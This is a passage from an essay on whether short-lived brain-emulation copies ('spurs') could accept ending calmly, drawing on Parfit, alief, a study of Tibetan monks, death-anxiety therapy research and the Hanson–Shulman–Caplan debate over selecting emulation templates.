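Hayworth believes that further study can change the feeling itself. He says we have learned to "feel" the earth turning under us when we watch the sun cross the sky, and that he now feels as protective of his future uploaded self as of his future physical self. But his comparison with eyesight suggests otherwise, because people who learn about the thumbnail-sized patch of sharp vision do not start to see the rest of the room as a blur. He also describes caring for an extra person, whereas a spur has to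 care less about its own end. The first does not guarantee the second, since a father may be fiercely protective of his daughter and still be terrified of dying.

Gleiser said he would not be comfortable dying for his copy, because no measurement is perfect and the copy would only resemble him. This is a fair objection to scanning a brain, but computers routinely copy data without error. An emulation of Gleiser therefore could not raise the same objection to making a spur, though it might still resist being ended.

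### Parfit at the green button

The philosopher Derek Parfit described both the comfort that an argument about the self gave him and the fear that remained. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that a person's continued existence consists only of physical and psychological continuity, such as the links between an experience and a later memory of it. Like most of us, he had once believed that there is some deeper fact about whether a future person will be us. His life had then seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people, and his death seemed less bad.

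Parfit tested the change by imagining teletransportation. A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body and destroys it, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars. He was convinced that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. But he thought that in the cubicle, about to press the button, he might suddenly have doubts and pay extra to go by spaceship. He compared this to looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper and feeling afraid even though he knew he was safe. He thought reviewing his arguments might reduce the fear enough for him to press the button, but he expected never to lose it completely.

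Parfit thought he could probably comply, but he did not expect to feel complete acceptance. He is a favourable case, because he had worked out the arguments himself and was glad of their conclusion. He warned that they might affect other people differently. The philosopher David Hume fell into despair after thinking hard about his own sceptical arguments, and recovered by dining and playing backgammon with his friends. Parfit's argument could also lead someone who took it the wrong way to despair, because it makes teletransportation acceptable partly by lowering the value of ordinary survival. On his view, the deep fact that the traveller fears losing was never there, even on the spaceship. A spur that accepted this might stop worrying about ten o'clock, but it might instead decide that it had always had reason to worry.

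Parfit also found that he could stun his concern for his own future by vividly imagining an operation after which there would be no answer to whether he had survived, and then reconvincing himself that the question was empty. He thought this would be useful before torture or a firing squad. The effect was brief, but a spur needs to stay calm for only an hour, or perhaps only for its last five minutes.

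This may not apply to a spur, for two reasons. First, *So It Goes*, an essay on the self and time, quotes another passage in which Parfit says his view relieves, among other things, "the fear not of near but of distant death," and a spur's ending is near. Second, the person who steps out on Mars will remember pressing the button, but nobody will remember the spur's last minute, so that minute lacks the links of memory to a later person that Parfit found consoling.

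### The glass walkway

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, calls reactions like Parfit's fear at the window "aliefs". An alief is a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses to act that something in a person's surroundings or mind sets off automatically. Her leading example is the Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe it is safe, or they would not step onto it, but they also have an alief that is roughly "I am very high up and should get off."

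Gendler argues that this is not hidden doubt. Visitors are not hoping to be lucky, as someone playing Russian roulette would be. She imagines her child in danger on the far side of a chasm with a glass bridge. She would cross to save him, completely certain that the bridge would hold, and she would still shudder. A spur could likewise be certain that its ending amounts to forgetting and still feel afraid.

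Reassuring scripts for spurs could backfire, judging by an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin that Gendler describes. The experimenter poured sugar from one container into two bottles while each participant watched. The participant then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were reluctant to have a drink sweetened from the second bottle, although they knew it held sugar and the label denied that it was poison. Seeing the word "poison" was apparently enough to put them off. Telling a spur shortly before it ends that this is not death might have a similar effect.

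*Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong, 2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases, so we don't need a new kind of mental state. If a spur's fear came from a leftover belief, a better argument might remove it, but if the fear is an alief, more argument would not help. Gendler also relies on an experiment in which people walked more slowly to the lift after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age, and later attempts to repeat it have failed. The fear people feel when standing on glass high above the ground does not depend on that experiment, and anyone can check it on a glass floor in a tall building.

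The spur's position differs from the visitor's in two ways. The visitor can see the drop, and Gendler suspects that she would have to close her eyes to cross an ordinary chasm like it. The spur sees only an office, which should help, but closing its eyes would not stop it from thinking about ten o'clock. The visitor also has little doubt that the glass will hold, while a spur may have both an automatic fear and an honest doubt, each of which could make the other harder to dismiss.

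According to Gendler, people cannot choose their aliefs, because aliefs come from associations formed by their own experiences and those of their ancestors. But practice can change these associations, so someone who crosses the glass walkway every morning may eventually stop hesitating.

### Monks who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monks come closer than any other large group to holding the belief that spurs supposedly need. Their tradition teaches that no self persists even from one moment to the next, and that people fear death because they mistakenly believe that one does. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who reject this mistaken belief fear death less.

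The study compared monks at two monasteries in India with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars also answered some of the questions as a good Buddhist ought to.

About 520 people answered the questions about belief. They rated how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also said how far they agreed that some core self stays the same throughout life. A checklist of ten reasons not to fear death, from which they could tick, included the reason that no self stays the same over time. A group of 1,585 people then filled in a 31-item questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four items concerned the destruction of the self or personality.

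| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Comforted by the absence of a lasting self | Fear of losing the self (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 9% of nonreligious, 0% of Christians | 3.33 nonreligious, 3.11 Christian |
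| Scholars' ideal answer | – | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

The monks had learned the doctrine thoroughly. Every one of them rated his connection with himself in five years as zero, and their answers about a core self were statistically indistinguishable from the scholars' ideal. Yet their fear of losing the self, which the doctrine is meant to cure, was far greater than any other group's. Averaged over all six aspects that the questionnaire measures, their fear of death was similar to that of most other groups, so the claim in the paper's abstract that they feared death more than anyone else is too strong.

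A second task gave a similar result. Nichols and colleagues asked 1,181 people to imagine that they had six months to live and that a single dose of medicine could give them another six. They could keep the dose or let it go to a stranger with the same disease, who might gain much more time from it. About 72% of the monks would have kept it even if it gave the stranger more than five extra years, compared with 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of American Christians.

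Nichols and colleagues doubt that the result is a fluke, since it came from two separate monasteries and both tasks gave similar results. They also rule out weaker belief in an afterlife as the explanation, because the monks professed as much belief in one as the other religious groups did. They think the monks sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. When you remember a first kiss, it seems to have happened to you, even if you believe there is no self. In the tradition's most famous autobiography, the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief, and he writes about it as something that happened to him.

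They suggest that the doctrine may remove the sense of continuing from one life to the next but not the sense of continuing within this one. A monk would then expect death to end the only self he really feels he has, while Christians and Hindus can still rely on a soul. This explanation requires the monks to believe in life after death without feeling that the life will be theirs. That combination is strange, but a spur could end up with something like it. The forgetting view might persuade a spur that it was never more than a pattern of memories, which would take away the comfort of a soul without weakening its present sense of self.

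Other explanations are harder to rule out. The comparison cannot show that the teaching caused the fear. People who worry about annihilation may be more likely to become monks or stay in a monastery, and monks probably spend more time thinking about their deaths than online survey workers do. They may also have understood the questions differently, since "the self" is a technical term in the texts they study. They could also have misread the scale, which ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect". The researchers reversed the scores afterwards, so a group that read the scale backwards and meant 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal, would appear in the results as 5.74. But lay Tibetans answered in the same language and showed no such result, and the medicine task did not use that scale.

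The most important limitation is that none of the monks were long-term meditators. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self acquired from doctrine, which reasoning can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. On this account, the monks had studied Buddhist teachings but had not done the meditation needed to remove the innate sense of self. Nichols and colleagues left a comparison with experienced meditators to future research.

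Later studies have addressed this question indirectly. Calkin, Singh and Medvedev (2025), in *Exploring fears of death and dying using network analysis*, found that people with more meditation experience had less death anxiety, but their groups were small and calmer people may be more willing to meditate. *Embracing change*, a study of long-term users of the psychedelic drink ayahuasca, found that acceptance of impermanence partly explained the differences between users and non-users in how they dealt with death. This appears to contradict the result for the monks, although accepting that everything passes is not the same as denying that one has a self.

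*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* reports brain recordings made while participants saw their own face or a stranger's, paired with words about death or other unpleasant words. When a picture breaks a pattern, the brain normally produces a distinct response about a quarter of a second later. In earlier work by the same team, this response was missing when people's own faces appeared with words about death, which the team took as a sign that the brain resists connecting death with oneself. The response was also missing in long-term ayahuasca users. Resistance is a lot to infer from a missing response, but the result fits the possibility that someone can accept death in every way a questionnaire measures while an automatic reaction stays the same.

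### Treating the fear of death

Therapists have more practical experience than philosophers in changing this fear. They usually treat phobias by correcting a mistake. Someone who is afraid of dogs overestimates the chance of a bite, and spending time with friendly dogs lowers that estimate. Heidenreich, Noyon and colleagues (2021), in *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, point out that fear of death need not involve a mistake, because the patient really will stop existing.

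Therapy seems to reduce the fear of death. *The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety* (Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 randomised trials and found that treatment lowered death anxiety by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Nearly all the benefit came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change unhelpful thoughts and habits of avoidance. Its effect was 1.7 standard deviations, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.20 for other therapies. If scores follow a normal curve, this means the average CBT patient ends up less anxious than about 96% of untreated patients.

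That would be an extraordinary result for any psychological treatment, and it does not justify much confidence because Menzies and colleagues rated most of the trials as poor quality. In *Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) later compared treatments across 15 trials of people who were ill. They found that a form of cognitive therapy adapted for hospices significantly reduced death anxiety. The trials had 926 patients in total, or about 60 each, so a few unusual results could change this finding. *Death Anxiety Among Peer Caregivers of Older Persons in Two US Prisons* cites an online trial of CBT in which at least one aspect of death anxiety fell after seven modules, an encouraging but modest result.

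People with advanced cancer are closer to the spur's position than most therapy patients are. In *Reduction of death anxiety in patients with advanced cancer in short-term psychotherapy*, Oberth, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied how these patients' death anxiety changed during a trial of CALM, a short therapy designed for them. They noted that little is known about how to reduce death anxiety in this group. In the original trial, non-specific counselling relieved depression and distress as well as CALM did. If the same holds for death anxiety, a sympathetic listener may matter more than the particular technique.

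The content of CBT is more informative for spurs than the size of its effect. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, a review, reports that the most effective programmes centred on graded exposure, in which patients face what they fear in steps of increasing difficulty. Heidenreich and colleagues list steps such as writing a will, reading obituaries, watching cremations, imagining one's own decaying body and resting in a coffin. Therapists also question beliefs such as "my children's lives would be ruined if I died" and the expectation that death will be painful.

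A spur would gain little from that questioning because it already knows that the children will still have their parent and that the shutdown will not hurt. Its remaining fear would not rest on a mistaken belief. Exposure might still reduce that fear, but nobody is sure how. Heidenreich and colleagues observe that exposure to spiders teaches people that they are unlikely to be bitten, whereas it is unclear why lying in a coffin should make coffins less threatening.

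### How a fear fades and comes back

The usual explanation of exposure is extinction learning. If a rat hears a tone before each of several electric shocks, it soon freezes at the tone. If experimenters then play the tone repeatedly without the shock, the freezing fades. The rat has acquired a second memory, that the tone is harmless, rather than simply unlearning the danger. The new memory competes with the old one and usually overrides it.

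The fear returns easily, which is how researchers know that the first memory survives. It may come back after a few uneventful weeks or after one unexpected shock. It also comes back when the rat hears the tone outside the cage where it learned that the tone was safe. The psychologist Mark Bouton, whose experiments established much of this, showed that the memory of safety depends more on its setting than the memory of danger does. Therapists therefore try to practise in many places, so that a patient who has become comfortable with the clinic's dog does not panic at a dog in the park.

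Therapists also watch for safety signals, things the patient credits with preventing a disaster. Someone who enters a crowded shop only with a friend may learn only that shops are safe with a friend, and still be afraid to go alone when the friend is ill.

An emulated brain would learn in the same way, but its experience would not prepare it for its own ending. An original that makes a spur every morning is exposed to being copied so often that it should soon stop minding. Because it never remembers the end of a spur's hour, though, it has learned to be calm only at nine o'clock, when the copy is made, and only as the one who continues. At five to ten the spur is about to end, which its training never covered. The experiments on rats suggest that an old fear would return at this point.

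Exposure to dogs works because the patient expects to be bitten and is not. Apart from the change of setting, a spur that fears non-existence also cannot learn this way, because it cannot stop existing and then discover that this was fine.

### Rehearsing an ending

An employer could try to change how copies feel about ending by staging mock endings. It would make a copy, tell it that it will end at ten o'clock, and go through the whole routine of the last few minutes. At ten, the computer would pause the copy and then restart it instead of deleting it. The employer would use this copy as the source of later spurs, so that they would remember the rehearsal. Employers might also use mock endings to test who stays calm.

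The copy would learn some useful things. The clock, the farewell message and the last instructions would become familiar. If its heart pounded, it would learn that the pounding passes. It would also learn, correctly, that approaching a stop is painless.

But it would also learn that people who say it is about to end are wrong. Suppose a copy goes through 20 mock endings and the employer then starts 1,000 spurs from it. Each spur remembers 20 countdowns and 20 rescues. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, puts the chance of another rescue at 21/22, or about 95%, but all 1,000 spurs then end.

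A thoughtful spur would see the flaw in this estimate, since every countdown it could remember is one it survived. But automatic reactions depend more on repetition than on statistics. The spur might believe that it was about to end and still feel, from habit, that someone would restart it. This would be the reverse of the glass walkway, because the belief would be frightening and the alief reassuring. The spur might be calm, and an employer might not care why. But a spur that is calm because it expects a rescue that will not come has not accepted its ending as a kind of forgetting.

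That calm would also be fragile, because rescue is a safety signal. Any sign that today's ending was real, such as a different room or a new phrase in the instructions, might bring the fear back. To prevent this, the employer would have to make real endings look identical to rehearsals and not tell the spur which it was in. If the employer lied, its copies would gradually learn to distrust everything it told them, including the assurance that their originals were well. It could instead say truthfully that one countdown in ten was a rehearsal, but the spur would then spend its last minutes hoping for a rehearsal, without the calm of someone falling asleep.

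Announcing every rehearsal beforehand, as with a fire drill, would be more honest. The copy would get used to the routine without learning to expect a rescue when the employer said the ending was real. However, exposure seems to work best when the person expects something bad and it doesn't happen. A copy that knows it is in a drill expects nothing bad, so the drill would probably remove its nervousness about the procedure but little of its fear of the ending.

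An employer could also train the original by letting it work for an hour and then restoring it to its state before that hour. It would find a note explaining that it had lost an hour, look at the finished work, and notice that it felt well. After many such mornings, losing an hour might seem as ordinary as sleeping through a train journey. This would give the original real experience of what the forgetting view describes, but only from the point of view of the person afterwards. It would not remember waiting for the restoration, when it might have been frightened.

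Even with both mock endings and restorations, an emulation could never remember waiting for a real ending and then finding that all was well. It can remember the wait before a mock ending only because no loss took place, while a restoration involves a real loss but erases the memory of the wait. A patient who has had an anaesthetic remembers both lying down and waking up, and can connect the two the next time.

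### Growing up among people who end

Emulations might learn from others what they cannot learn from their own experience. In the 1960s, the psychologist Albert Bandura showed that children who were afraid of dogs became bolder after watching another child play happily with one. Similarly, a spur might work alongside dozens of others and see them finish their tasks, say goodnight and stop without fuss. Its original might have heard colleagues talk casually about spurs for decades.

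Hayworth predicts that once surgeons have performed a few uploads, asking whether the upload is really the same person will seem as silly as asking it about someone with a new heart. He compares uploading to an operation in which surgeons cool the brain until its cells stop communicating, for up to an hour, so they can repair a dangerous blood vessel. A frightened patient today can read hundreds of reports about people who lived normally after this operation.

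Those reports come from the people who underwent it. A spur can hear from originals who have made spurs and feel fine, but not from a spur that has ended. The child with the dog shows that the dog does not bite, but a colleague who stops calmly shows only that a spur can be calm beforehand. That is still useful to know, unless everyone is pretending. In a workplace where fear at the end is embarrassing, each spur might hide its own and assume that the others had none. Spurs would then reliably follow the custom while each faced its ending with a fear it thought unusual.

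Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, shows how such a custom could spread without anyone winning the argument. He calls destructive uploading "metaphysically terrifying" and says that it takes daring to go ahead without knowing whether one will survive. He borrows an example from a novel by Greg Egan, in which flesh-and-blood people refuse to upload because they do not regard it as survival. Radiation from colliding stars then kills them all, and only the uploaded people remain, though they never persuaded their opponents. If emulations that accept spurs make many more copies than those that refuse, a new spur would likewise meet few doubters, whether or not the doubters were right.

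In a footnote, Mandik credits the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel with suggesting that daring depends partly on one's surroundings. Someone who is confident of surviving still counts as daring if nearly everyone else expects disaster, but the same act may take no daring if all their neighbours are equally confident. This is plausible for many human fears. Early railway passengers, for example, were nervous at speeds that now seem ordinary.

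Human evidence that custom can reduce the fear of losing oneself is weaker. Living in a monastery, where members agree about the self and hear the doctrine every day, did not make the monks calm. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese, who grew up in Buddhist cultures and mostly denied having a core self, feared losing the self about as much as American Christians did. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues had earlier studied whether a Buddhist upbringing changes attitudes to death, and found that the effects were often significant but not always the expected ones.

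But Buddhists grieve for their dead friends, as everyone else does, whereas a spur's friends can still see the original the day after the spur ends. Children in every human culture learn what death means partly by losing people they know, and in a society of emulations a spur's ending would rarely cause such a loss. Someone who had lived there for a century might never have associated a spur's ending with loss. The first emulations would lack this advantage, because they and their spurs would remember the funerals they had attended as humans.

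## Could people who do not fear ending be chosen as templates?

An employer of spurs could look for someone who never had much fear of death, rather than try to rid someone of it. One such person might be enough, because a single scan can supply as many workers as there are computers to run them. The monks who still feared losing the self would then matter less, since the employer could leave them out.

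### Copying the willing

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is offered payment for a copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. If she keeps agreeing, the pay of contract lawyers falls to the lowest wage she would accept. By then, many of the lawyers who would have refused have lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her, so her attitudes have spread through the profession.

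Hanson applied the same reasoning to endings. Suppose a copy could take on a venture that might pay very well but would probably fail, leaving it unable to pay for its computer. Many people would refuse because they would see the likely outcome as death. Others would take the forgetting view. Hanson expected the second group to win out, and thought investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He mentioned, but did not recommend, the equivalent of drugs and even torture as ways to change values further. He suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

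According to Slate Star Codex, emulations who hold the forgetting view will volunteer for short tasks, and everyone else will fall behind economically. If this is right, it hardly matters whether the view is true. Copying also passes on an outlook far more reliably than parenthood does, because a fearless woman's children may be timid, but her copy starts out exactly as fearless as she is.

However, willingness to be copied is a poor guide to how the copy will feel. A selfish man who does not regard copies as himself would sign almost any contract about what happens to them. His copy would be just as selfish, but it would care only about itself. If an employer advertised for volunteers, people like him would sign as readily as people who hold the forgetting view.

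A similar problem affects the people Hanson expected to prevail, who value life even when it is hard or short. Someone who would rather have one hard hour than none has a good reason to agree to be copied, but the copy shares that love of life and so has a reason to want a second hour.

### Loyalty or a contract

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicted that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could take its templates at moments of peak productivity, which he thought might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. Copies that cared mainly about themselves would rather escape than make that sacrifice. When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, even a modest advantage would let the self-sacrificing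 groups outbid everyone else for hardware.

For Shulman's purposes, people could accept the sacrifice for different reasons. Some agree with Parfit that psychological connections matter and identity does not. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives Parfit's teletransporter, while slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Others might think that the copy dies and still be willing, like a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Someone who cares only about results might accept replacement by an emulation that would do more good. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine some mixture of these views with high productivity.

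These people would feel differently at five to ten, even if an employer treated them as interchangeable. The soldier believes she is about to die. She may be terrified, and her courage would make her comply without making her feel acceptance. The person who cares about results could be just as frightened. Only followers of Parfit have a reason to think nothing terrible is happening, and Parfit himself expected to still feel some fear at the button. The survey is also an imperfect guide, as Shulman noted, because its question was about a traveller whose replica comes after them. A spur's original is more like a sibling, since both continue from the same earlier person.

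Shulman did find a reason why even a self-centred emulation might want its copies to be loyal to each other. Suppose A is about to split into B and C. She cares equally about both because she will become both, so she would want B to care as much about C as about itself. This gives her a motive to train herself to care that way before the split, but it doesn't show that the training would work. Hayworth's John ran into that problem when he learned which copy he was.

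Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation would agree that its copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. He expected some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less selection than devotion to a group would require. Because genetic and cultural evolution have long favored loyalty to one's team, pushing loyalty further would probably reduce other traits, such as mental agility.

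Hanson is probably right that a contract is easier to obtain than devotion, but it provides even less of the calm that the forgetting view promises. He compared emulations to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their own land did not feed them. Property rights may have stopped a hungry farmer from taking his neighbour's grain, but they did not make him calm about starving. A spur may likewise honour its original's agreement and still fear ending.

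### Would employers want docile people?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks Hanson has not taken selection seriously enough. In a review of *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib, he pointed out that Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how ordinary people behave, while also saying that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint.

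Caplan later argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who owned the first emulations would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Pure self-interest, he reasoned, would lead owners to choose docile people and treat them as slaves. Owners would also know what to demand, because they could run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see how much these achieved, and punish any later copy that did less. In another post on Econlib, he added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience.

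Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that docile people are not the best workers. In the post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any workers who fit the description. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he argued that docile people are poorly suited to jobs that need creativity, careful thought, initiative or the ability to inspire others. Docility could outweigh those qualities only if emulations rebelled often and caused large losses. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or have to be killed against their will.

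In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson proposed the few hundred most productive people in the world as the best comparison for emulations, and said that threats of pain do not motivate them. Caplan replied that those people are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Hanson also surveyed research on slavery and found no support for Caplan's view, but Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some statements in the survey were wrong and others contestable.

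Much of Hanson's forecast depends on whether Caplan is right that emulations would be robot-like. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book and judged him about 80% wrong. Caplan supposed, for example, that robot-like emulations would get upset about doing a bad job for their owners but not about events in their own lives. Hanson set aside a few of Caplan's verdicts and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19. Half of those 12 came from the assumption that emulations would be robot-like.

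Both economists are discussing docility, which is slightly different from not fearing one's own ending. A docile person may obey while terrified, and an argumentative surgeon who would make a bad servant might not mind ending at all. Caplan's own argument shows the difference, because he lists sudden death among the threats that owners could use, and that threat works only on workers who fear death. The Soviet physicists worked hard because they wanted to live. An owner who relied on this threat to manage emulations would have a reason to choose people who still had the fear.

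Hanson's employers have no such reason, but they would not pay much to remove the fear either. Suppose one template's spurs stay calm throughout, while another's do 5% more work but are terrified for the last minute, after handing in their reports. In the competitive market Hanson describes, employers would choose the second template. Competition would favour felt acceptance only to the extent that fear interrupts work or leads to resistance.

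### How much people differ

Selection can work only if some people are much calmer about death than others, and questionnaires suggest that they are. Cuniah, Bréchon and Bailly (2021), in *Validation of the Revised Collett–Lester Fear of Death Scale*, asked 590 French adults how much various aspects of death troubled them, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Items about being dead, such as never thinking or experiencing anything again, averaged 2.66, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Items about dying, such as pain and mental decline, averaged 3.79. This difference is encouraging for Hanson, because a spur's ending involves no pain or decline, so the spur would have to overcome only the weaker fear.

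If the scores for being dead followed a normal curve, about 4% of people would be at or below the bottom of the scale. Someone who would be calm when run as a spur could therefore be uncommon but not extremely rare. But the scores came from volunteers who answered questions online and had no reason to think they were about to die. The scale also cannot distinguish someone who seldom thinks about death from someone who would stay calm while waiting for it.

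Personality predicts some of the variation in fear of death. Cuniah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between overall fear of death and neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried, sad and easily upset. The correlation was weaker, at 0.21, in *The Relationship of Fear of Death Between Neuroticism and Anxiety*, a survey of about 300 adults during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hanson expects successful emulations to be less neurotic than most people because less neurotic people are more productive. If he is right, employers would end up with emulations that fear death somewhat less, even without selecting for this.

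Choosing people with low neuroticism would not reduce fear of death much. Based on the French figure, someone two standard deviations below average in neuroticism would typically be only 0.72 standard deviations below average in fear of death, and still more afraid than about a quarter of the population. Screening for low general anxiety might work better. *A meta-analysis of death anxiety in people living with or beyond cancer* combined 14 studies and found a correlation of 0.59 between general anxiety and death anxiety. That still leaves about two thirds of the variation in death anxiety unexplained, so an employer could not rely on a calm manner in an interview as evidence that someone does not fear death.

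Age is a less reliable guide to who fears death. Older people in the French study were less afraid of their own death (a correlation of −0.29), which would help if, as Hanson predicts, most emulations will have lived for 50 or more subjective years. In the pandemic survey, older people were more afraid (a correlation of 0.19), perhaps because Covid-19 was much more dangerous for them. If so, older people's calm about death depends partly on feeling safe, and a spur about to end has less reason than most to feel safe.

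In twin studies, genetic differences account for roughly 40% of the variation between people in neuroticism, a share called heritability. The heritability of death anxiety itself is less well established. It would matter a great deal for breeding fearless workers but hardly at all for copying them, because a scan captures a person's calm whether it came from genes, a happy childhood or a long illness. Heritability would mainly help an employer decide where to look for candidates, for example among the relatives of a promising one.

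### A woman who never panics

One case linked to a gene shows how calm a person can be. A 66-year-old woman had an operation on her thumb at a hospital in Inverness, Scotland, and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards, although patients normally find the operation very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, reported that she had been this insensitive to pain all her life. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed that she had touched something hot, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a pleasant glow in her mouth.

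She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The doctors described her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

The researchers traced her condition to two genetic differences. One was a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other was a small deletion nearby, in a stretch of DNA they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son had the deletion without the variant, and he was partly insensitive to pain. It remained unclear how the deletion affected the enzyme. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) took up that question in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*.

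Habib and colleagues thought that there were probably more people like her, since she had reached 66 without a diagnosis. A rough calculation supports this. They found a similar deletion in one man among the roughly 2,500 people in a public genetic database, and about 45% of people carry at least one copy of the FAAH variant. If the two occur independently, about 1.4 million people in the world have both. This estimate is based on one man, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

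Nobody reported measuring the woman's fear of death, so choosing her as a template would be premature. Her calm in a car accident is good evidence of a weak defensive response, but not as good evidence of low death anxiety. SM, the woman without an amygdala, also seemed fearless until breathing carbon dioxide made her panic. Someone as cheerful as the first woman may also have an especially strong wish to go on living.

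The woman also had long-standing memory lapses, often forgetting a word in the middle of a sentence or where she had put her keys. Mice without a working FAAH gene are less anxious, and researchers have found short-term memory problems in animals after blocking the enzyme or raising anandamide. If the same biology produces both the calm and the lapses, an employer could not copy one without the other, and forgetting words would hinder a spur that has only an hour to write a report.

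### Eight people in eight billion

Suppose one person in a thousand would be calm about ending as a spur, and one in a million has the skill an employer wants. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 have the skill. If calm and skill are independent, eight of those 8,000 are also calm. An employer needs only one template for a job, so eight seems like enough.

But even a weak link between the two traits changes this number a lot. The table assumes that both traits follow normal curves and that they are linked in the same way at the extremes as in the middle.

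| Correlation between calm and skill | Expected number of people with both |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.13 |
| −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 130 |

The correlation between skill and calm has a large effect because a one-in-a-million skill is almost five standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.2, people with that skill are on average one standard deviation calmer than the population, and about one in 60 of them is as calm as the calmest one in a thousand people overall. If it is −0.2, there is only about one chance in eight that a suitable person exists anywhere. A correlation of 0.2 is no stronger than the link between neuroticism and fear of death in the pandemic survey. Ordinary studies of a few hundred people can easily miss a correlation of 0.1.

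Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. If productive people are less neurotic, as Hanson believes, the correlation should be positive. But Ngo suspected that his fear of death helped to keep him ambitious, and people who have become the best in the world at something usually have a lot they still want to do. The woman from Inverness was calm but had a poor memory. The correlation may also differ between jobs. For example, calm people might be easy to find among surgeons but rare among novelists.

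The eight people also have to agree to the scan. If each had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, the chance that none would agree is 43%. Hanson suggested that many of the first people scanned might be cryonics patients, who arranged to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival. People make that arrangement because they badly want to go on living, so the first people scanned might fear ending more than the general population does.

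An employer could find more suitable people by accepting less skill, but one that gave up much skill would lose business to one that did not. If employers chose from the most skilled one in 100,000 people, and skill were independent of calm about ending, 80 people would be suitable instead of eight. However, Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, whom he compares with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

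The employer would also have trouble finding the eight. Suppose a questionnaire identifies all eight but also passes 5% of everyone else. Among the 8,000 skilled people, it would pass the eight who are calm and about 400 who are not, so only one in 50 of those who passed would be suitable. To do better, the employer would have to emulate people and see how the emulations behave when they are actually about to end. As long as scanning destroyed the brain, about 400 people might have to give up their bodies before the employer found the eight.

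### Running copies to their endings

An employer can test an emulation in a way that would be impossible with a person. The employer starts a copy at nine o'clock, truthfully tells it that it will end at ten, gives it work and observes how it behaves. At ten, the employer deletes the copy and starts another from the same saved state. Unlike the mock endings considered earlier, these endings are real, and every trial begins with a mind that has never been through one. At a thousand times human speed, a single computer could run 3,000 one-hour trials in three hours.

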